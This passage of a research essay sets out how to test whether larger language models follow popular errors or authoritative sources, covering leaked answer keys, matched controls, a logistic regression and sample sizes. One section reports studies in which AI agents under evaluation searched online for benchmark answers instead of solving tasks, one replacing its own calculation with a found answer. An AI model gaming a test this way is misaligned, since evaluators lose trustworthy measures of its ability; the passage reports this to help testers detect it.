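The older model's gap can't come from publication, so the published items may be a little easier. Subtracting that gap from the new model's leaves about 20 points. Chance could shift this figure by about 13 points either way with 200 items in each set, but by about 41 points with only 20, which would make the comparison useless.

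The remaining 20 points could come from leaked keys or from debunking. To tell them apart, the tester can recount the popular pages and look only at published items whose support ratio hasn't changed. If the gap is as large on those items, leaked keys are the likelier cause. If it disappears, the new model has probably learned from the corrections.

Even the 60 per cent may be too high, because training on some items can raise scores on others. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3's base model on 10,000 examples, including four reworded copies of each of 125 reasoning puzzles. Compared with the same training without the copies, accuracy was 16.9 points higher on those puzzles and 11.4 points higher on 125 others from the same test. Comparing the two sets of puzzles would have revealed only about a third of the inflation. Part of the 11.4-point difference arose because the model trained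 without copies got worse. Two Qwen models showed similar gains on puzzles left out of their training.

Unlike puzzles, which share methods of solution, these items test separate facts, so learning a rule about IRAs doesn't help a model answer a question about waterproof cameras. But a model trained on published disagreement items could learn a general habit, such as rejecting whichever answer sounds familiar. The matched control items would reveal this habit, because their familiar answers are correct.

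### New questions about old rules

Another defence is to use material that didn't exist when the model was trained. Training data that ends in 2025 can't include a guideline revision made in 2026 or questions about it.

If a guideline was revised after the model's training data was collected, the model can't have learned the new version. When it gives the old recommendation, it is repeating the only version it saw, so we can't tell from that answer how it chooses between a popular claim and a correct one. A fresh revision is therefore a poor item for testing how a model handles disagreement between sources, though it is a good test of whether the model recognises the limits of its knowledge.

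Testers should write new questions about old rules. For example, a tester could write a question this month about a section of the tax code that hasn't changed in decades. The statute and the popular error both had time to enter the training data, but the question and its answer key did not. Reddy M and Karmakar similarly recommend private questions written after the models' training ends. This protection is temporary, since each new model has a later training cutoff, and it doesn't prevent a model with web search from finding leaked answers.

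### Models that look up the answer

CAISI, a US government centre at NIST that evaluates AI systems, distinguishes training on leaked answers from finding them during a test, which an agent can do even when the benchmark is newer than the model. In late 2025, CAISI reviewed its own past tests and found that some agents had looked up solutions online, although successful cheating was fairly rare on most of its benchmarks. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, used a language model to help read agents' logs and found that some agents searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, instead of solving the task. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) lists this kind of lookup, which can't be detected from a final score, among the threats to a test's validity.

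Han and colleagues found that three search agents from Perplexity retrieved copies of the benchmark from Hugging Face for about 3.4 per cent of HLE questions and about 1 per cent of questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers. One agent replaced its own calculation with the answer it had found. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15 per cent. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a page from the site, perhaps because their search tools couldn't read its dataset previews.

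Medical exam questions are more exposed, because revision sites and forums have copied them for years. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that run many searches before answering. One of them, Tongyi Deep Research, found the answer online for nearly a quarter of the questions from MedMCQA, a set based on Indian entrance exams. Its provisional answers were correct 19 per cent of the time just before it found a leaked answer and 79 per cent just after. The first figure is low partly because the researchers marked the agent wrong when it had no answer yet.

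A high rate of leakage doesn't always change the score much. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99 per cent with web search and 97 per cent without. Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks inflated scores by up to 4 per cent across the benchmarks they studied.

Blocking Hugging Face leaves copies on other sites. Restricting an agent to pages from before the test's release should remove more copies, but Han and colleagues note that their filter relied on date information that some pages lack. Restricting an agent to trusted sources can also fail. An agent called Valyu, which seems to search curated sources such as PubMed, opened no leaked answers for the 100 MedQA questions, but its leakage rate was 78 per cent on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.

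The PubMedQA result suggests that a disagreement test needs to define what counts as a leak. In an open-book version, the agent is supposed to find the statute, so blocking the government's website would defeat the purpose. Only a page that contains the test question counts as a leak. The tester should therefore write each question in fresh words and search the agent's logs for that wording, because a search for the answer would also flag the statute. In a closed-book test, the tester can switch off the search tool.

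### Secrecy and public scrutiny

Keeping a test's questions and answers secret makes mistakes in them harder to find. FutureHouse could challenge HLE's chemistry and biology answers only because HLE's developers had published them. If the test had been secret, models might have continued to lose marks for correct answers because of the same errors in the answer key.

Guha and colleagues describe this trade-off in legal AI. Openness builds trust and lets outsiders find errors, but an organisation can't safely reuse a benchmark once it has released it. In their example, an academic study reported that a Thomson Reuters legal research tool made things up in 33 per cent of its answers, and the company replied that its own tests showed an error rate of about 10 per cent. Unlike the academics, the company had not published how it built its test, so outsiders can't tell whether the choice of questions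 explains the difference.

Academics also have less freedom to keep a test secret, since journals and conferences typically require them to put a benchmark online. Guha and colleagues mention partial release as a compromise, which suits disagreement items well. A tester could publish the method, the page counts and a random share of the items, and let outside experts inspect the rest in confidence. Readers could then judge the quality of the answer keys from the published items, and the tester could use the hidden ones as siblings for measuring leaks.

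Testers should publicise the correct answer when the popular error is dangerous, even though this may turn the item into a control. For example, most popular pages might wrongly describe a drug as safe for a group of patients.

Hidden items also go out of date. Guha and colleagues point out that the right answer to a question about eviction can differ between counties and change from year to year, so a legal test needs regular revision anyway. The tester can publish old items as new ones replace them, which lets critics examine a complete answer key after a delay. The main obstacle is the cost of writing new items. According to Sun and colleagues, GPQA's 448 expert-written questions cost more than $120,000, or about $270 each.

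## How can a scaling test separate popularity from correctness?

A tester with expert-checked, unpublished items still has to find out why a model gets some of them wrong. If a model scores 50 per cent on yes-or-no disagreement items, its answers may all be random, or it may apply half of the rules correctly and repeat the popular error about the rest.

### Why disagreement items need controls

Matched control items can separate these cases, because popular pages get them right. The table shows how five idealised models would score on yes-or-no questions:

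| How the model answers | Disagreement items correct | Control items correct |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses every time | 50% | 50% |
| Knows half the rules and gives the popular answer to the rest | 50% | 100% |
| Always gives the popular answer | 0% | 100% |
| Always rejects the popular answer | 100% | 0% |
| Knows every rule | 100% | 100% |

Without the controls, the guesser would look like the model that knows half the rules, and the model that rejects everything familiar would look like an expert. Lin and colleagues used trivia made from TruthfulQA's questions as controls of this kind.

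The comparison is fair only if the model had a similar chance to learn the correct answers in both sets. If the disagreement items came from obscure rules and the controls from famous ones, a model that simply didn't know the obscure rules would also do worse on the disagreement items. The tester should therefore match the two sets on how many documents give the correct answer, and vary how many give the wrong one.

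### Four kinds of item

The design crosses two factors. One is whether the popular answer is correct, and the other is how large its majority is. These invented page counts show an example of each combination:

| | Majority of 2 to 1 | Majority of 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Popular answer correct (control items) | 100 correct pages, 50 wrong | 100 correct pages, 10 wrong |
| Popular answer wrong (disagreement items) | 100 correct pages, 200 wrong | 100 correct pages, 1,000 wrong |

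Every kind of item has 100 correct pages, so a difference in accuracy is unlikely to come from how often the model saw the correct answer. The wrong pages all give the most common wrong answer. Each group should also have as many items whose correct answer is yes as items whose correct answer is no, or a model that tends to answer no will do better on some groups than others.

Disagreement items with a large majority may be hard to find. Even the most widely supported of Jia and colleagues' 12 medical claims had a majority of only about 2 to 1 in Dolma. Some specialist rules may have larger ratios, but a tester would have to count to find out. If few items reach 10 to 1, the tester can use each item's actual ratio instead of sorting items into groups.

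### Asking each question three ways

Control items show whether a model does worse where popular pages are wrong, but not whether it also knows the correct answer. To find out, the tester can ask each question in three wordings. The rule about caching web pages gives an example:

> Does the HTTP response directive "no-cache", used without an argument, forbid a browser's cache to store the response?

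> According to RFC 9111, does the HTTP response directive "no-cache", used without an argument, forbid a browser's cache to store the response?

> What do most websites say: does the HTTP response directive "no-cache", used without an argument, forbid a browser's cache to store the response?

The correct answer under the standard is no. If the page counts confirm that most websites get this wrong, the correct answer to the question about websites is yes. These are the most informative patterns:

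| Plain question | RFC 9111 named | Most websites | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The model learned only the popular answer, or can't recall the standard |
| Yes | No | Yes | It learned both answers and gives the popular one by default |
| No | No | Yes | It learned both answers and gives the correct one by default |
| No | No | No | It doesn't know that the error is popular, or it answered whether the claim is true |

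A model that follows popularity in the full sense will often answer yes, no, yes, while one that follows correctness despite knowing the popular error will answer no, no, yes. Four other patterns are possible, and they mostly suggest inconsistency. A model that guessed would produce each of the eight patterns 12.5 per cent of the time, so the tester should report all eight.

Naming a document may also hint that the familiar answer is wrong. The control items can detect this. If the question is about "no-store", the correct answer is yes in all three wordings, so a model that switches to no when the question names RFC 9111 is reacting to the hint.

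There is some evidence that naming a source in the prompt makes models quote it more. Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023), in *According to*, added phrases such as "Answer according to Wikipedia" to questions and measured how much of each answer appeared word for word in Wikipedia. Their best prompt raised this overlap by 5 to 105 per cent across the models they tested. They also ran experiments with PubMed and the US tax code. But a model can quote a document more often and still report its rule incorrectly, and accuracy varied with the exact phrase. ChatGPT answered 77.8 per cent of one set of trivia questions correctly with no added phrase, 78.8 per cent when told to answer according to Wikipedia, and 70.1 per cent with a phrase that introduced the answer as a direct quote.

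Weller and colleagues also found that the effect grew with model size. This complicates a scaling test, because better instruction-following alone may make a large model improve more when the question names a document. The tester should try several phrasings and compare the improvement on disagreement items with the change on controls.

### When a model answers a different question

The question about websites works only if the model reports what the websites state instead of judging whether they are right. Models often confuse questions like these. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models distinguish belief, knowledge and fact, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a larger version of the study in 2025. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), the researchers put 13,000 questions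 to 24 models.

*Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (Dolan, 2025) describes a test based on 1,000 statements, half of them true and half altered to make them false. In one task, a user stated a belief and then asked the model whether the user held it. The right answer is yes even if the belief is false. GPT-4o's accuracy was 98.2 per cent for true beliefs and 64.4 per cent for false ones. DeepSeek R1, a model built to reason before answering, fell from over 90 per cent to 14.4 per cent. The models often corrected the false statement instead of confirming that the user believed it.

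Newer models recognised 95 per cent of false beliefs that the prompt attributed to people such as James or Mary, but only 62.6 per cent of the user's own. The higher figure is encouraging for a question about websites, which also concerns what others claim. But the prompt stated James's belief, whereas a model has to recall from training what most websites state. The false statements were also altered facts, which may not be popular errors.

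Small changes in wording had large effects on accuracy. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on false beliefs fell from 94.2 to 63.6 per cent when the question changed from "Do I believe" to "Do I really believe". *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) later tested 18 ways of stating a belief on ten open models. Accuracy was 50 points higher for true claims than for false ones after "I vaguely remember", but 14 points lower after "I seriously doubt".

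Nguyen and Salim also identified a likely cause. In a sample of the models' written reasoning, 42.9 per cent of the answers mainly checked whether the claim was true. On false claims, those answers were right 25.1 per cent of the time, compared with 75.8 per cent for the rest. They then added instructions about fact-checking to the prompt. For common verbs such as "believe" and "think", average accuracy on false claims changed as follows:

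| Instruction | Accuracy on false claims |
|---|---|
| None | 48.3% |
| Fact-checking required | 37.2% |
| Fact-checking allowed | 56.8% |
| Fact-checking forbidden | 80.7% |

One instruction corrected many of the errors, so most of them came from answering the wrong question. A tester could similarly ask the model to report the websites' answer, whether or not it is right. Nearly a fifth of the answers were still wrong with the best instruction, so the tester would also need to check whether the model can answer this question. For example, the tester could put five short pages in the prompt, four of which make the error, and ask what most of them state. Failure to recall the websites could not explain a wrong answer, because the pages are in the prompt.

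Even without this confusion, a model's view of what is popular may be unreliable. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, asked 35 models whether they agreed with each of 4,407 everyday statements and whether most people would. The two answers differed only about 10 per cent of the time, though for many of the statements they may rightly have been the same. Claude 3 Opus, however, rejected the saying that eighty per cent of success is showing up but correctly predicted that most people would accept it.

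van de Sande, Acar and colleagues (2025), in *On Fact and Frequency*, asked three models to estimate, on a scale of 1 to 100, how often people make certain statements about the climate. The statements were false claims rewritten to sound uncertain. The models gave somewhat higher estimates for statements they did not classify as false, so their judgments of frequency and truth were related. The researchers had no real frequencies to compare with the estimates. A tester should therefore take prevalence from page counts and use the question about websites only to help interpret the other two answers.

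### A regression with a product term

The tester can now measure how answers to the plain question depend on model size and page counts together. A logistic regression does this by predicting the log-odds of a correct answer, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Log-odds are 0 at 50 per cent accuracy, about 2.2 at 90 per cent and about −2.2 at 10 per cent. The model is

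log-odds = *a* + *b* log *N* + *c* log *R* + *d* (log *N* × log *R*)

where *N* is the number of parameters in billions, *R* is the number of wrong documents divided by the number of correct ones, and both logarithms are to base 10. Disagreement items have a positive log *R* and control items a negative one, so this single number covers both factors in the design. If either count is zero, the tester can add a half to both before dividing.

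Here *a* is how well a 1-billion-parameter model does when the two answers are equally common, and *b* is how much a tenfold increase in size helps on those items. The coefficient *c* is how much a tenfold increase in the ratio changes the 1-billion-parameter model's log-odds, and it should be negative under either hypothesis. The coefficient of the product term, *d*, is how much this effect changes with each tenfold increase in model size.

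If larger models follow popularity more closely, the ratio affects them more and *d* is negative. If they increasingly follow correctness, the ratio affects them less and *d* is positive. If *d* is zero, a larger model improves by the same amount in log-odds whatever the ratio.

A natural benchmark for the dependence on prevalence is a model that exactly reproduces the proportions in its training text. It would give the correct answer a probability of 1 / (1 + *R*), so the log-odds of that answer would fall by 2.3 for each tenfold increase in *R*. This benchmark applies when the tester records probabilities, because recording only the most likely answer makes the dependence look steeper.

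### Better scores with more dependence on prevalence

Suppose *a* is 0, *b* is 0.6, *c* is −0.5 and *d* is −0.8. These invented coefficients give the following accuracy on equal numbers of the four kinds of item:

| Parameters | Correct pages lead 10 to 1 | Correct pages lead 2 to 1 | Wrong pages lead 2 to 1 | Wrong pages lead 10 to 1 | All items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 62% | 54% | 46% | 38% | 50% |
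| 10 billion | 87% | 73% | 55% | 33% | 62% |
| 100 billion | 96% | 86% | 64% | 29% | 69% |

The largest model depends most on prevalence. From the smallest model to the largest, the difference between the outer columns grows from 24 to 67 points, and the effect of a tenfold increase in the ratio grows from −0.5 to −2.1 in log-odds, which is close to the effect of copying the proportions in the text. Average accuracy also rises, from 50 to 69 per cent overall and from 42 to 46 per cent on the disagreement items, so a tester who looked only at these averages might wrongly conclude that larger models follow correctness.

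With these coefficients, larger models do worse only where wrong pages outnumber correct ones by more than about 5.6 to 1. A test limited to majorities of 2 to 1 would show improvement on every kind of item. Under the correctness hypothesis, the values in the columns would instead get closer together as models grew, and those in the last column would eventually rise well above 50 per cent.

The regression uses log-odds because differences in percentages can change with model size even without a product term. Smith and colleagues' formula for recalling scholarly references has no such term. It gives an 8-billion-parameter model a score of 0.08 on a topic with 1,000 works and 0.17 on one with 100,000. For a 405-billion-parameter model, the scores are 0.51 and 0.72. The difference more than doubles, but only because the formula's curve is steepest around 0.5.

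A negative *d* can also arise just because the smallest models know very little. A model that guesses every answer does not depend on prevalence, so its dependence can only grow as it starts to learn. Under the correctness hypothesis, dependence might rise as models learn the popular answer and fall once they learn the rule behind the correct one. A single product term would not show this rise and fall, so the tester should also estimate each model's dependence separately and plot it against size.

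The tester can also repeat the analysis using only items that every model answers correctly under the wording that names the document. If the larger models still depend more on prevalence, ignorance of the document probably isn't the reason. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions will pass this filter half the time, so the tester should require correct answers to several phrasings of each question.

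### Which models to test

Testing both the base model and the post-trained model at each size can show whether post-training changed how much the answers depend on prevalence. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the tester has to write the three wordings as text for the model to continue, such as an entry in a list of questions and answers. If a model was trained with web addresses attached to documents, the tester can also put an address before the prompt. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* reports that a real or invented address can steer such a model's behaviour.

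One base model per size may not be enough, because a model's score can depend on when its training stopped. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested saved copies of the open OLMo 3 and Apertus models from different points in pretraining. In one task, they showed the models obviously true or false claims, then tested them on surprising truths and common misconceptions. Performance moved up and down during training instead of steadily improving. On a subtraction task whose example answers happened to count upwards, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model scored 81 per cent after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0 per cent after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion.

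The same models' scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable, so a tester wouldn't notice the problem there. Merging five checkpoints (saved copies) reduced the swings but did not remove them. A scaling test should therefore use several checkpoints near the end of pretraining at each size, and include the differences between them in the margin of error. Otherwise, an apparent effect of size could come from when the developer stopped training.

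The amount of training also matters. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the link between how often a fact appeared and whether OLMo recalled it emerged early and grew stronger as training continued. If the larger models in a family also trained on more text, a tester could mistake the effect of longer training for an effect of size.

The regression needs a model's size and counts from its training text, and only fully open model families provide both. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which are not fully open, *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) used counts from Dolma instead, although nobody outside the companies that trained these models knows how much their training text overlaps with Dolma.

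Developers of the strongest commercial models usually don't disclose their size. A tester can still measure how strongly each of these models depends on the stand-in ratio and compare successive releases from the same developer. Newer releases differ from older ones in much more than size, so these results are a useful supplement to the scaling test but don't belong in its regression.

When combining results from several open model families, the tester should let each family have its own starting level. Nguyen and colleagues did this in their study of common sense and found that a tenfold increase in size went with an 8.6-point increase in their score (95 per cent interval 3.4 to 13.4). Smith and colleagues found that models with the same number of parameters could differ by up to 0.23 in recall, so comparing a small model from one family with a large one from another could easily mislead.

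### Settings and scoring

When testing models that reason before answering, the tester should use the same reasoning setting at every size. If only the largest model reasons at length, the tester can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of size. Reasoning may help a model recall a statute it would otherwise miss, but DeepSeek R1's results on false beliefs suggest that it can also lead a model away from the question. The tester should run each item once with little reasoning and once with a lot, if the model allows both.

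The main test should be closed book, because the ratio in the formula describes what the model learned in training. An open-book version has the advantage of letting the tester choose the ratio. The prompt could contain one passage from the statute and one, two or ten popular pages that contradict it. The popular pages should be different texts, because repetition alone swayed the models that Schuster and colleagues tested. This version measures how a model weighs documents in its prompt, so its results need a separate regression.

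Abstentions need their own category, as they did in Rayeed and colleagues' questions about contraindications, and the tester should also separate popular errors from other errors. The regression can then compare correct answers with popular errors, and the tester can report how often each model gave neither. If the tester uses probabilities and an item has many wrong answers, including all of them when calculating the correct answer's share of the probability avoids exaggerating the model's preference for it.

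Length can also distort probabilities. It did in Krestnikov's experiments, even though the false solutions were on average only 0.58 tokens shorter. An authoritative answer with an exception will often be several words longer than the popular one. Questions with one-word answers avoid most of this problem, provided the tester also varies the order of the options.

### How many items the test needs

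The test has to detect a difference between two changes in accuracy, such as a 10-point rise on control items and no change on disagreement items from a small model to a large one. This takes more items than comparing two scores. Because both models answer the same questions, the tester can compare them item by item. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a power analysis that estimates how many questions this kind of paired comparison needs to detect a given difference.

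Each item scores 1 if only the large model gets it right, −1 if only the small one does and 0 otherwise. Suppose that 15 per cent of the disagreement items change in each direction. The average change is 0 and the variance is 0.30. Among the controls, 20 per cent improve and 10 per cent get worse, so the average is 0.10 and the variance is 0.30 − 0.10², or 0.29. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of items of each kind is

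*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 + 0.29) / 0.10² ≈ 463

The test would need about 926 items altogether. At $100 an item, the expert fee in the earlier example, checking the answers would cost about $93,000. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take roughly four times as many items.

This calculation treats every item as independent, but results on questions about the same section of a statute are related, because a model that has learned the section will tend to get them all right. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes how to allow for this by giving each group of related questions its own intercept in the regression. If each rule supplies four items and their results have a correlation of 0.2, the test needs 1.6 times as many items, or about 741 of each kind. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, can estimate the number of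 items needed for simpler comparisons between two models and correct for related questions.

Adding test items makes the comparison between two particular models more precise, but it doesn't show that size caused the difference. Evidence for that depends on how many model sizes and families the tester includes. Even with 10,000 items, a difference between two sizes of one family could come from something peculiar to either model.

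### Which parts researchers have already tried

Published studies have met many of these requirements separately:

| Study | Part of the design it met | Main part missing |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Popular errors, matched controls and several sizes | Page counts |
| Jia and colleagues | Documents counted on both sides of real claims | Enough claims, and a comparison by size |
| Smith and colleagues | Size and frequency in one formula | Popular wrong answers and a product term |
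| *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* | Known ratios from 2 to 1 up to 100 to 1, and several sizes | Answers that contradict each other |
| Krestnikov | Contradictory answers in known proportions, up to 3.08 billion parameters | Specialist documents |
| Rayeed and colleagues | Facts compared within each drug, and five sizes | Popular pages that contradict the label |
| Canale | Popular errors and seven sizes of base model | Page counts |

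*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* comes closest to measuring the product term, because it varies both relative popularity and model size. But it varies only one at a time, so the results don't show whether popularity mattered more in larger models. That would require testing several popularity ratios at every model size.

No published study seems to have combined specialist texts, counts of both answers, matched controls and several model sizes. The open model families Pythia and OLMo 2 would be reasonable starting points. Pythia has more sizes, but its largest model, with 12 billion parameters, may not have learned many obscure rules. OLMo 2 goes up to 32 billion parameters, but its 7, 13 and 32 billion parameter models span less than a fivefold range, which makes it harder to detect whether dependence on prevalence changes with model size.
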